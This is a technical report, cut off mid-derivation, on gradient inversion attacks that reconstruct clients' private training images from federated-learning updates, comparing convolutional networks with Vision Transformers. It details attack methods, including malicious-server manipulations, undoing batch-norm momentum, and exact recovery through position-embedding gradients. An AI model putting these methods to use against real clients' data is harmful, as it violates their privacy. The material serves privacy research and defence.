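# Gradient inversion against Vision Transformers: how it differs from attacks on convolutional networks, and how to defend against it

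## Federated learning, shared gradients and the two kinds of image network

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client uses its own data to work out how the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) should change, and sends only that change to a central server. Gradient inversion attempts to reconstruct a client's training data, usually images in published research, from what the client sent. The best-known attacks target convolutional networks, which were for years the standard design for recognising images. Vision Transformers, a newer design, cut an image into patches and process it quite differently. Researchers disagree about whether gradients from Vision Transformers are easier or harder to invert than those from convolutional networks. Much of the disagreement comes from differences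 in experimental set-up, including the measure used to score a reconstructed image.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named federated learning and gave it its usual form. In each training round, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights w. Each client computes an update on its local data and returns it. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and applies the average to the model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, list Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and a reinsurance risk model at WeBank among the systems that use federated learning.

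The update comes in two versions. In FedSGD, short for federated stochastic gradient descent, client k runs its data through the model once and computes the gradient gₖ, which holds one number for every weight: the rate at which the model's error, or loss, changes with that weight. The server then takes a single step with learning rate η, where client k holds nₖ of the n examples:

w ← w − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

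In federated averaging (FedAvg), each client makes E passes over its nₖ examples in minibatches of B, taking E·nₖ/B gradient steps locally, and then returns its updated weights. FedSGD is the special case of one pass with all the data in one batch. The extra local steps save bandwidth by reducing the number of communication rounds. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with synchronised gradient descent.

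FedSGD gives an attacker a gradient computed at weights the server already knows. FedAvg gives only the difference between the weights sent to the client and the weights it returns. That difference is a sum of gradients, and the client computed all but the first at intermediate weights that the server never receives. An attacker can work around this, at least in easy cases. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) simulated the same number of local steps on a guessed image and compared the totals. With one image and a small untrained convolutional network, even 100 local steps did not hurt the reconstruction. With eight images in a single batch, five passes gave reconstructions as good as one pass did, but splitting the eight into minibatches of two reduced the quality somewhat. The only failure they could produce with one image required a learning rate so high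 that training itself would have diverged.

Larger batches make reconstruction harder. When Geiping and colleagues averaged the gradient over 100 images, most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, though a handful still showed what the picture was of. The attacker's best case is therefore one image and one local step, and *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) uses that setting for nearly all its tests for this reason. If an attack fails there, that is strong evidence that it would fail in harder cases, but a success is little evidence that it would work against a client with thousands of photographs.

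In the founding paper on federated learning, McMahan and colleagues wrote that updates "will generally contain much less" information than the raw data. They noted that when a model's inputs are word counts, the non-zero gradients reveal exactly which words a user typed, but a dense model such as a convolutional network seemed to them a harder target. Valadi and colleagues later described a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a readmission model together. The national privacy authority concluded that the local weights might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project did not continue.

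### What the server may do

An honest-but-curious server follows the training protocol and only stores and analyses the updates it receives. A malicious server alters the model or the protocol so that the updates leak more. Researchers usually assume that either kind of server can read each client's update separately.

Gradient inversion is much easier when the server may cheat. Geiping and colleagues call it "near-trivial" in that case. A server that controls the architecture can place a fully connected layer first, because a short calculation recovers that layer's input from its gradient. A server that controls only the weights can set the convolutions to pass the image unchanged to the classification layer. It can also swap two rows of that last layer, so that a trained network gives the wrong class and the client's gradient, which might otherwise have been close to zero, becomes large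 and informative.

The main disagreement about how seriously to take such a server is over whether clients would notice the manipulation. *TIGER* (2026) and *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) both exclude it because clients who audit the model may detect the manipulation. *No More Guessing* (2026) instead assumes that clients trust the server and load whatever weights it sends without checking them, but it still doesn't allow the attacker to add layers or change activation functions.

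The boundary between the two is less firm than their names suggest, because papers that assume an honest-but-curious server can give it different powers. Geiping and colleagues do not let an honest server change the architecture to suit the attack. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) also assumes an honest-but-curious server, but lets it prescribe the architecture before training begins, including extra trainable position embeddings. The paper argues that clients would plausibly adopt this design because the server discloses it openly and it improves accuracy. That may be so, but the added parameters also make the images easier to retrieve.

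### Gradient matching

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, supplied the idea behind most later attacks. The attacker knows the weights w and the client's gradient g. The attacker does not know the image x or its label y, and so invents a dummy image x′ and a dummy label y′ and searches for the pair whose gradient comes closest to the real one:

minimise over x′ and y′: ‖∇L(x′, y′; w) − g‖²

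Here L is the loss and ∇L its gradient with respect to the weights. The attacker starts with random noise as x′. In each iteration, the attacker runs x′ forward through the network, compares the output with y′ to get a loss, and runs backpropagation to get the dummy gradient, just as an honest client would. The attacker then measures the squared distance between the dummy gradient and g, differentiates that distance with respect to the pixels of x′, and adjusts each pixel to reduce it. Unlike in ordinary training, the weights stay fixed and the data changes.

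The last step differentiates a gradient, so the network must be twice differentiable. Zhu and colleagues therefore altered their ResNet, a common type of convolutional network. They replaced its ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero and have a kink at zero) with smooth sigmoids, and removed the strides, the jumps by which a filter skips positions. They used random weights and small images. For a batch of N images, the average gradient is the same whatever their order, so the search has N! equally good solutions and has trouble converging on one. Updating one dummy image at a time restored convergence.

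Geiping and colleagues carried the method to trained, unmodified networks and to images of ImageNet size, 224 by 224 pixels. (ImageNet is the standard collection of labelled photographs.) They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction carries the information about the image. So they dropped the squared distance in favour of cosine distance, which compares directions only, and added a total-variation term, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages noise. With g′ for the dummy gradient:

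minimise over x′: 1 − ⟨g′, g⟩ / (‖g′‖ ‖g‖) + α·TV(x′)

The total-variation term is the simplest kind of image prior, meaning knowledge of what natural images look like. The original ablation, on a trained ResNet-18, separates its effect from that of the new distance measure, though later accounts tend to credit the two together. The full method scored 20.1 decibels on PSNR, a measure of closeness explained below. Going back to squared distance lowered the score by five decibels, while dropping total variation lowered it by 0.2, well inside the margin of error. The largest loss, 15 decibels, came from replacing Adam with L-BFGS, the optimiser that Zhu and colleagues had used. Even in this early work, which attack was stronger depended on the network. On the small, smooth, untrained network it was built for, Zhu and colleagues' method reached 46 decibels, against 18 for the new one. On a trained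 ResNet it reached 7, against 14 for the new one.

Results also varied from image to image. From a trained ResNet-152, Geiping and colleagues recovered a nearly clear photograph of two tench, but almost nothing of a black swan. The attack objective has hardly changed since. Valadi and colleagues still use cosine distance plus total variation as their base, and observe that newer attacks differ mainly in their priors and in what they assume about the attacker.

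### Reading the label from the last layer

The objective of Geiping and colleagues has no dummy label in it, because there is usually no need to search for one. A classifier ends in a fully connected layer that turns a vector of features a into one score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class i is

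gᵢ = pᵢ − 1 for the true class, and gᵢ = pᵢ for every other class.

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so exactly one of these numbers is negative, and it marks the label. The client does not send the gᵢ as such. But the gradient of the last layer's bias for class i is gᵢ itself, as *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) sets out, and the gradient of that class's row of weights is gᵢ·a. (Dividing the second by the first yields a, the features, which is the short calculation for fully connected layers mentioned above.)

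Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, turned this into an attack that recovered the correct label every time on three datasets, compared with 79% to 90% of the time for the joint search of Zhu and colleagues. If the features are never negative, as after a ReLU, only the true class's row has negative entries. Otherwise, the attacker looks for the row whose inner product with every other row is negative. Against a Vision Transformer, the attacker needs this second test or the bias gradient, because the final features can be positive or negative.

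Zhao and colleagues needed a separate gradient for every image. For an averaged batch of K images, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021), in *See through Gradients*, find the smallest entry of the weight gradient for each class and take the K classes where it is most negative as the labels. This assumes non-negative features and no repeated labels. The second assumption is reasonable for a few dozen images drawn from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but not for a dataset with ten classes. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026), the attacker can handle repeated labels by recovering an image first, then trying every class and keeping the one that best explains the bias gradient at neurons that only that image activates. Many experiments skip label recovery and give the attacker the labels.

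### The convolutional network

A convolutional layer consists of filters, each a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3 pixels across all channels of the input (red, green and blue for a colour image). The layer slides each filter over the image, using the same weights at every position. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results, which produces a map of responses. The areas a filter covers at neighbouring positions overlap, so most pixels enter several sums. Later layers repeat the operation on these maps, shrinking them along the way, and a fully connected layer at the end computes the class scores.

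Because a convolutional filter's weights are shared across the image, its gradient is the sum of contributions from all the windows it passed over, with nothing to show which window contributed which part. Zhu and colleagues noted that the input of a fully connected layer can be recovered directly from its gradient, but that this doesn't work for a convolution, where the features far outnumber the weights. This is why the attack searches for the input iteratively.

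Sliding filters also respond to a shifted object in the same way, but at a new position. Geiping and colleagues tested a network whose convolutions wrap around the image edges, so it has no fixed reference point. The attack recovered the object's appearance but not its position. In ordinary networks, the zeros that pad the border reveal the position.

Most convolutional networks also contain batch normalisation layers. For each channel, such a layer subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both computed over every position in every image of the current batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. It also keeps running averages of these statistics for use after training. When clients share these averages, an attacker gains a source of information besides the gradient.

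### The Vision Transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) adapted the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. This report uses the paper's ViT-B/16 model ("Base" size, patches of 16 by 16 pixels) as a running example.

An input of 224 × 224 pixels yields a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each containing 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The first layer, the patch embedding, multiplies every patch by the same learned matrix E to produce a token, a vector with 768 channels. Both figures are 768 only by coincidence in this model size, but this makes E square. Square matrices are usually invertible, and if E is, anyone who knows E and a token can compute the patch's pixels.

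The network then puts one extra learned vector, the class token, in front of the 196 patches, and adds to each of the 197 tokens a position embedding that marks its place. With x₁ to x₁₉₆ for the patches, c for the class token and P for the table of position embeddings, the input to the rest of the network is

z = [c; x₁E; x₂E; … ; x₁₉₆E] + P

In the original model, the position embedding P is learned, so the client sends its gradient to the server along with the others. Without P, the network would have no information about where each patch was in the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress that a convolutional network has locality and translation equivariance built into every layer, while a Vision Transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

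Twelve identical layers follow, each with two parts:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

In self-attention, three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of all 197 tokens, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Every token can therefore use information from every other token from the first layer onwards, whereas a single small convolutional filter covers only adjacent pixels. ViT-B/16 runs self-attention in twelve parallel "heads" of 64 channels each. The MLP, a pair of fully connected layers, then processes each token separately, expanding it from 768 channels to 3,072 and back.

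LN stands for layer normalisation. It rescales each token by the mean and variance of that token's own channels, so it needs no batch and keeps no running statistics for a client to share. The "z +" at the start of each line is a skip connection, also used in ResNets, which adds the block's input to its output. A final linear layer computes the class scores from the class token alone.

ViT-B/16 has 86 million parameters, and one image consists of 150,528 numbers, so the gradient supplies over 500 values for every unknown. Geiping and colleagues point out that even with more equations than unknowns, the difficulty of inversion depends on how non-linear and ill-conditioned the equations are. The MLP blocks use GELU, a smooth activation, and the network is twice differentiable without modification, so a lack of smoothness is not the obstacle.

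### Scoring a reconstruction

Three measures recur in this literature. The first, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is computed from the mean squared error (MSE) between the original and reconstructed pixels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals −10·log₁₀(MSE), which is the form *MAUI* (2025) uses for reconstruction attacks. The typical pixel is off by a tenth of the full range at 20 decibels and by almost a third at 10 decibels.

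SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows at matching places in the two images and averages the results. For windows x and y with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₓᵧ, it is

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. The factors with μ reward equal brightness, and those with σ reward equal contrast and pattern. A perfect match scores 1.

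LPIPS runs both images through a trained network and measures the distance between their internal features, so a lower score means a closer match. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* because pixel measures miss differences that people notice. Blurring, for example, changes a picture greatly to the eye but only slightly in squared error. They collected 484,000 human judgements, mostly on which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original, and deep features matched those judgements far better than PSNR or SSIM did.

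SSIM can score a reconstruction too low or too high. Its covariance compares pixels at identical positions, so if a reconstruction shows a recognisable dog a few pixels to the left, the covariance and the score both drop sharply. Gradient inversion regularly produces such shifts. In a smooth region such as sky, both variances are near zero, so c₂ dominates and the second factor of the formula is close to 1 whatever the picture shows, which means a reconstruction can score well just by getting the average colour right.

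Valadi and colleagues observed both effects. One reconstruction from a ResNet-18 scored 0.054 and kept visible structure from the original, while another, from a variant with reordered layers, scored 0.041 and showed nothing meaningful. A third, from a modern convolutional network called ConvNeXt-T, scored 0.343 but contained only traces of colour. These scores are not strictly comparable, because the ResNet images were small and the ConvNeXt image was 224 pixels wide, but readers do compare such scores across papers. PSNR has the same weakness. Geiping and colleagues found that reconstructions from a trained ResNet looked better than those from an untrained one but scored six decibels lower.

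*Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues, 2023) tested how well image-similarity measures match human judgements of leakage. The study attacked 14 classifiers and asked five people per reconstruction whether they could recognise what it showed. It then ranked the classifiers by how much they leaked, according to the people and according to each measure. On Kendall's scale, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, SSIM's ranking agreed with the human ranking at 0.29 and LPIPS's at 0.40. The tests that established LPIPS used blurred, noisy and otherwise processed image patches, not the output of attacks, which may be why it does less well here. Valadi and colleagues therefore inspect the images as well as using SSIM to judge whether an attack has worked.

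## Why attacks built for convolutional networks weaken on transformers

Gradient matching works, in principle, on any network the attacker can differentiate twice. But on ImageNet-sized photographs, the gradient alone gives poor reconstructions even from a convolutional network. When Yin and colleagues attacked a batch of eight images on a ResNet-50 by matching gradients alone, the reconstructions scored 10.8 decibels, against 10.0 for the random noise the attack started from. Their full attack, GradInversion, reached 12.9. Most of the improvement came from statistics stored in the network's normalisation layers and from assumptions about how a convolutional network handles space. A Vision Transformer stores no such statistics, and the spatial assumptions fit it badly.

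### Matching batch statistics

GradInversion adds several penalties to the gradient distance. One of them compares the features of the dummy images x′ with reference statistics at every batch normalisation layer l:

R(x′) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x′) − mₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σₗ²(x′) − vₗ‖

Here μₗ(x′) and σₗ²(x′) are the mean and variance of each channel when the dummy batch runs through the network, and mₗ and vₗ are the reference values the attacker wants them to match.

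Each mean is the average response of one filter over every position in every image. If a filter responds to vertical edges, its mean limits how much vertical edge the batch can contain, and its variance limits how unevenly those edges are spread. Filters in deeper layers respond to textures and parts of objects, and a noisy image usually doesn't match their statistics even if its gradient is close to the client's. A ResNet-50 has 26,560 of these filters, each with a mean and a variance, which gives the attacker 53,120 reference numbers. These statistics rule out most of the unnatural images that the gradient term alone would allow, but they can't determine the images on their own, because eight images contain 1.2 million pixel values. They also carry little information about where anything is, because they are averages over all positions.

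Adding this penalty, together with total variation and a penalty on large pixel values, raised PSNR from 10.8 to 12.1 decibels and lowered LPIPS from 0.919 to 0.655. Yin and colleagues added all three at once, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the batch statistics. A second comparison comes closer to isolating it. The full attack scored 12.929 on PSNR and 0.484 on LPIPS when it used the private batch's own statistics as the reference, and 11.235 and 0.633 when it used the running averages stored in the trained network, which describe the whole dataset.

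Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that the published code of Geiping and colleagues also gave the attacker the private batch's exact statistics, which the accompanying paper did not emphasise. That attack uses the statistics differently, to normalise the dummy images so that the dummy gradient comes from the same function as the client's.

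Huang and colleagues then withheld the statistics and let the attacker estimate them during the search. For batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels square, average LPIPS worsened from 0.41 to 0.49. For a single ImageNet photograph, the attack no longer produced anything recognisable. They also pointed out that federated learning doesn't require clients to share these statistics, since each client can keep its running averages private.

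### Undoing the momentum update

Many systems do share the running averages, because the server needs them for the global model. What the client returns is a blend, however. After each batch, a normalisation layer updates its stored mean by a momentum rule, where ρ is usually 0.1:

new mean = (1 − ρ) · old mean + ρ · batch mean

*Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack on medical images that simulates this update and adjusts the dummy images to match the client's new running averages more closely. At the usual setting, nine-tenths of each new average is the value the server sent out at the start of the round.

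Valadi and colleagues observe that the server has both ends of the update and can simply solve for the part it is missing:

batch mean = (new mean − (1 − ρ) · old mean) / ρ

With ρ = 0.1, the batch mean is ten times the new running mean minus nine times the old. Suppose the server sent out a running mean of 0.50 for a channel and the client's batch had a mean of 0.80. The client returns 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.53. The earlier attacks steer the dummy images towards 0.53 instead of 0.80. The server can recover the batch mean by computing 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80.

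The variance needs one more step, because the layer normalises with a variance calculated by dividing by n, the number of values in the channel, but stores one calculated by dividing by n − 1. If the stored variance went from 1.00 to 1.06 and n is 256, the server calculates 10 × 1.06 − 9 × 1.00 = 1.60, then multiplies by 255/256 to get 1.594.

This requires no extra effort or new access from the attacker. On a ResNet-18 with batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, it raised SSIM from 0.030 to 0.054, the score of the partly recognisable reconstruction described earlier.

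The recovery is exact only if the client takes a single local step and the server knows ρ. After two steps, the new mean is 0.81 times the old mean plus 0.09 times the first batch's mean and 0.10 times the second's, so the server has one equation with two unknowns. Hatamizadeh and colleagues likewise report that their estimates worsen as the client takes more local steps. Dividing by ρ also multiplies any rounding error or added noise in the returned value by ten.

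### Layer normalisation stores nothing

Batch normalisation keeps running averages because the network may have to classify a single image at inference. A transformer's layer normalisation rescales each token using that token's own statistics, so it does the same calculation in training and at inference and doesn't need to store those statistics. The client still sends gradients for the layer's learned scale and shift, but the server has no old and new running means to subtract from each other.

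An attacker can still estimate the reference statistics by running other images through the network, as Valadi and colleagues do. For layer normalisation, they reduce the statistics to one mean and one variance per layer. ViT-B/16 has 25 such layers, so the attacker gets 25 pairs of numbers from substitute images, where a ResNet-50 could supply 26,560 pairs from the private images themselves. *GradViT* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022), an attack made for transformers, instead uses the statistics stored in a separate convolutional network.

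### Shuffled patches and identical gradients

Attacks on transformers also have trouble putting patches in their correct positions. In a Vision Transformer without position embeddings, reordering an image's patches changes neither the class token's output nor any weight gradient.

Let Z hold the 197 tokens as rows, with the class token first. Let Π be a permutation matrix that keeps the first row in place and reorders the other 196. An attention head computes queries Q = ZW_Q, keys K = ZW_K and values V = ZW_V. It then computes the attention weights A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where d is the number of channels in the head, and outputs AV. Suppose the head receives ΠZ instead of Z.

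1. The queries, keys and values become ΠQ, ΠK and ΠV.
2. The scores become ΠQKᵀΠᵀ/√d, the same numbers with rows and columns reordered. Softmax works on each row separately and gives each entry the same weight wherever it stands in the row, so A becomes ΠAΠᵀ.
3. The output becomes ΠAΠᵀΠV = ΠAV, because ΠᵀΠ is the identity.

The head therefore returns the same outputs in the new order. Layer normalisation, the MLP and the skip connections process each token separately, so they preserve this order, and the same holds through all twelve layers. Because the class token stays in place, its final value, the class scores and the loss are unchanged.

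For a linear layer Y = XW, the gradient with respect to W is XᵀG, a sum over tokens, where G = ∂L/∂Y has one row per token. Because the loss doesn't depend on the order of the patch tokens, applying a permutation Π to them permutes the rows of G in the same way, and the gradient stays the same, since (ΠX)ᵀ(ΠG) = XᵀΠᵀΠG = XᵀG. The gradients of the patch embedding, the biases and the normalisation parameters are also unchanged. With 196 patches there are 196! orderings, more than 10³⁶⁵, and they all give the same gradient.

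Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, prove a more general version, in which the tokens return to their original order before the output head. They show that most common network operations have this property, except sliding-window operations such as convolution. A convolutional filter combines adjacent pixels, so shuffling the blocks changes its sums along every seam, which changes the gradient.

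### What position embeddings change

With position embeddings, the token at position i is xᵢE + pᵢ. If patch j moves to position i, the token there becomes xⱼE + pᵢ, which in general matches none of the original tokens. The shuffled image no longer gives a reordered Z, so the first step of the proof fails and the gradient changes.

Different patch orderings would satisfy the attack's objective equally well in a Vision Transformer without position embeddings, but the ViT-B/16 that Hatamizadeh and colleagues attack in the GradViT paper has them. They nevertheless call Vision Transformers "permutation-invariant" and write that several orderings of the patches "can equally satisfy" the objective. The theorem of Xu and colleagues does apply to a network with position embeddings, but it concerns reordering tokens that already include those embeddings, not rearranging the patches of the image.

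Wrong orderings can still come very close, because the attacker's search is free to adjust the pixels. Suppose E is invertible, and the dummy image has at position i the pixels

xⱼ + (pⱼ − pᵢ)E⁻¹

This is patch j plus a correction. Multiplying by E and adding pᵢ gives xⱼE + pⱼ, the token that patch j had in the original image. If every position holds a patch corrected this way, the dummy tokens are the original tokens in a new order, and by the proof above every weight gradient in the twelve layers matches exactly. Only the gradients for E and the position embeddings don't match, the first because the pixels include the corrections and the second because its rows are in the wrong order.

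The patch projection E and the position embeddings together make up less than 1% of ViT-B/16's parameters. The penalty for a wrong patch order depends on how much weight the objective gives their gradients, and an attack written for convolutional networks would not normally give them extra weight. This probably explains why the misplaced patches described by Hatamizadeh and colleagues are so common in practice, even though the ambiguity in patch order is no longer exact.

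### Seams between patches

Even when the patches are in the right places, their edges tend not to line up. In *APRIL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran three existing attacks against Vision Transformers: one by Zhu and colleagues, one by Geiping and colleagues, and TAG, which was designed for language transformers. The reconstructions of ImageNet photographs were nearly unrecognisable, with strong block artefacts (a visible grid of squares that differ in brightness or colour). Average SSIM over 500 images was between 0.029 and 0.062 for the three attacks.

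The same attacks did much better on CIFAR-10, where they scored between 0.635 and 0.965 against a small four-layer transformer that divides each picture into only a few patches. So the older attacks fail on large images with many patches, not on all transformers. Too few iterations may also explain part of the failure, since Lu and colleagues stopped after 5,000 on ImageNet, while Huang and colleagues ran 24,000 on a single ImageNet photograph.

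The grid comes from the first layer. In a convolutional network, the filter's positions overlap, so neighboring pixels contribute to the same sums. A transformer's patch embedding has no overlap, so two pixels on either side of a patch border never enter the same sum in that layer. Only attention, in later layers, connects their patches. Because the first layer doesn't link adjacent patches, one can come out too bright and the next too dark.

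Total variation, the smoothness penalty, does little to correct the order of the patches. In a row of 224 pixels, only 13 of the 223 neighbouring pairs cross a patch border. Shuffling the patches doesn't affect the other 94%, so the total barely changes. The penalty also acts on one pixel and its neighbours at a time, so the easiest way to reduce it at a bad seam is to blur the seam. Swapping two patches would require changing 1,536 pixel values together, and the intermediate blends of the two patches match the gradient worse than either arrangement.

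An ablation in the GradViT paper supports this. Every run already included total variation, yet adding only a penalty on patch borders raised PSNR by two decibels.

GradInversion has another way to correct misplaced content that also assumes a convolutional network. It starts eight runs in parallel from different random points, aligns and averages their results, and pulls each run towards the average. On the ResNet-50 this lowered LPIPS from 0.655 to 0.484. It works because reconstructions from a convolutional network tend to shift the whole object slightly, which an alignment algorithm can undo. If runs on a transformer put the same patch in different places, there may be no smooth warp that aligns them, and averaging then mixes unrelated parts of the picture.

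### A closed-form attack that stops at attention

Some attacks avoid the search. *R-GAP* (Zhu and Blaschko, 2020) recovers the input of a convolutional network by solving linear equations one layer at a time, from the last layer back to the first.

Write xᵢ for the input of layer i, Wᵢ for its weights, zᵢ = Wᵢxᵢ for its output and σ for the activation, so that the next layer's input is xᵢ₊₁ = σ(zᵢ). For a convolution, Wᵢ is the large matrix that does the same job as the sliding filters. Suppose the attacker has already recovered xᵢ₊₁. The attacker inverts σ to get zᵢ, and computes how the loss changes with zᵢ (⊙ multiplies entry by entry):

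kᵢ = (Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ kᵢ₊₁) ⊙ σ′(zᵢ)

The attacker now has two sets of linear equations for the unknown xᵢ. One is Wᵢxᵢ = zᵢ. The other comes from the shared gradient, which is kᵢxᵢᵀ for a fully connected layer and a sum of such products over all positions for a convolution. The attacker solves both sets together by least squares, then moves on to layer i − 1.

Zhu and Blaschko start the process with a two-class classifier. The inner product of the last layer's weights with their gradient equals −μ/(1 + e^μ), where μ is the score multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). The attacker solves this equation for μ. It sometimes has two solutions, and the wrong one leads to a fainter copy of the image that has the same gradient.

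The method needs the first set of equations, from the layer's output, because convolutional layers have few weights. Sixteen 3 × 3 filters over a 32 × 32 colour image have 432 weights, so the gradient supplies only 432 equations for 3,072 unknown pixel values. The output supplies another 16,384. On a six-layer network and CIFAR-10 images, the method had a mean squared error of 0.010, against 0.050 for the attack of Zhu and colleagues. When Zhu and Blaschko narrowed one layer so that it no longer had enough equations, the method's error rose to 1.4, while the other attack's error stayed at 0.053. Given a batch of images, the method returns a blend of them.

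Zhu and Blaschko tested their recursive attack only on fully connected and convolutional networks, and it has no obvious extension to attention. The attack depends on each layer multiplying an unknown input by a known matrix. In self-attention, the output is AV, and both A and V depend on the unknown tokens, so even an attacker who had recovered the output perfectly would have no known matrix to invert.

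The backward half also fails, because the attacker needs A and V themselves to compute how the loss changes with the queries and keys, and the output doesn't determine them. In a convolutional layer, the attacker can compute the corresponding quantity, σ′(zᵢ), directly from the output.

The rest of the block also causes trouble for R-GAP, which needs an activation that always rises or always falls, so that each output has one possible input. GELU, the activation in the MLP, dips below zero before it rises, so an output of −0.10 can come from an input of about −0.25 or about −1.5. Layer normalisation removes each token's mean and scale, so its output doesn't determine its input either. Skip connections are less of a problem, and Zhu and Blaschko show how to handle them in a ResNet by recovering the inner layer first and subtracting its contribution. Lu and colleagues have a closed-form attack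 on certain transformers that takes the derivative it needs directly from the gradient of the position embedding, instead of working backwards from the output.

### A direct transfer test

The GradViT paper includes the most direct comparison of the same attack on convolutional networks and transformers, using batches of eight ImageNet images. The Fourier measure compares the frequency content of the original and reconstructed images, and a lower score means a closer match.

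| Attack | Network attacked | PSNR (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | Fourier measure (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradInversion | ResNet-50 | 12.929 | 0.484 | 0.175 |
| GradInversion | ViT-B/16 | 10.824 | 0.708 | 0.116 |
| GradViT | ResNet-50 | 11.635 | 0.454 | 0.076 |

GradInversion does clearly worse on the transformer by PSNR and LPIPS. Its PSNR there is 10.8 decibels, less than one decibel above that of random noise. By the Fourier measure, however, the transformer's reconstructions are better. This may be because the measure tolerates content in the wrong place, which is why Yin and colleagues adopted it. An image with the right textures in the wrong patches can keep much of the original's frequency content and still be useless to look at.

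Most of the drop comes from the statistics available to the attack rather than from the transformer itself. The ResNet-50 figures come from Yin and colleagues' original paper and depend on the private batch's exact statistics. With only dataset-wide statistics, GradInversion scored 11.235 decibels and an LPIPS of 0.633 on the same ResNet-50. Losing the exact statistics therefore accounts for 1.7 of the 2.1 decibels lost on the transformer and two-thirds of the change in LPIPS. The remaining difference is small for a test on so few images, and the transformer attack had no stored statistics at all.

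Convolutional networks also vary a good deal in how easy they are to attack. The ResNet-50 in the table was easier to attack because it had self-supervised training. Yin and colleagues reported 11.771 and 0.584 for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, and 10.729 and 0.693 for a ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 scores are about the same as GradInversion's scores on ViT-B/16.

When GradViT attacks a convolutional network, the ResNet-50, it has a lower PSNR than GradInversion but a slightly better LPIPS. The fairer comparison is with GradInversion without the private batch's statistics, since GradViT doesn't use them. GradViT beats that version's PSNR of 11.235 and its LPIPS of 0.633.

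## Exact recovery from patch and position embeddings

GradViT and GradInversion both search for an image whose gradient resembles the client's. An attacker may not need to search if the Vision Transformer has a learned position embedding and the client computed its gradient on a single image. In that case, the gradients of the patch and position embeddings form a system of linear equations in which the pixels are the only unknowns.

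### The gradient of the patch embedding

Patch i enters ViT-B/16 as the token xᵢE + pᵢ, where xᵢ holds the patch's pixel values, E is the patch-embedding matrix, and pᵢ is a position embedding. The token's error vector, δᵢ, is the derivative of the loss with respect to this token. Each of its 768 entries measures how fast the loss would rise if the corresponding channel of the token rose.

Take the single weight in E that connects pixel value b to channel a. Raising it by a small amount ε raises channel a of token i by ε·xᵢ[b], which changes the loss by ε·δᵢ[a]·xᵢ[b]. The same weight acts on every patch, so its gradient is a sum over all 196 of them:

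S[a, b] = Σᵢ δᵢ[a]·xᵢ[b]

For all the weights together, this becomes

S = Σᵢ δᵢᵀxᵢ

where S is the gradient of E, with one row per token channel and one column per pixel value. Each term is an error vector times a patch. The class token doesn't pass through E, so it contributes nothing. Sami, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, write the gradient of a linear layer deeper inside a Vision Transformer in the same form, as an average over all tokens and all images.

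Every row of δᵢᵀxᵢ is a multiple of the same patch, so each term has rank one. The rank of S is therefore at most 196, although a matrix of that size could have rank 768.

A convolutional layer's gradient is also a sum of error vectors times pieces of the image, but its dimensions are much less favourable to an attacker. ResNet-50 begins with 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels across three colour channels, so each filter has 147 weights. The filters move two pixels at a time and cover 112 × 112 positions.

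| | ViT-B/16, patch embedding | ResNet-50, first convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the gradient | 768 × 768 = 589,824 | 64 × 147 = 9,408 |
| Positions in each sum | 196 | 12,544 |
| Pixel values in the image | 150,528 | 150,528 |

If an attacker knew the error vector at every position, the ResNet's first layer would provide 9,408 equations for 150,528 unknown pixel values, or one equation for every 16 unknowns. A vast number of images would satisfy them. The transformer would provide almost four equations for every unknown.

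### Reading the error vectors from the position embedding

No parameter in ResNet-50 has a gradient that lists the first layer's error vectors position by position. In a Vision Transformer, the learned position embedding does. The network adds pᵢ to token i and uses it nowhere else, so raising a channel of pᵢ has exactly the same effect on the loss as raising that channel of the token:

∂L/∂pᵢ = δᵢ

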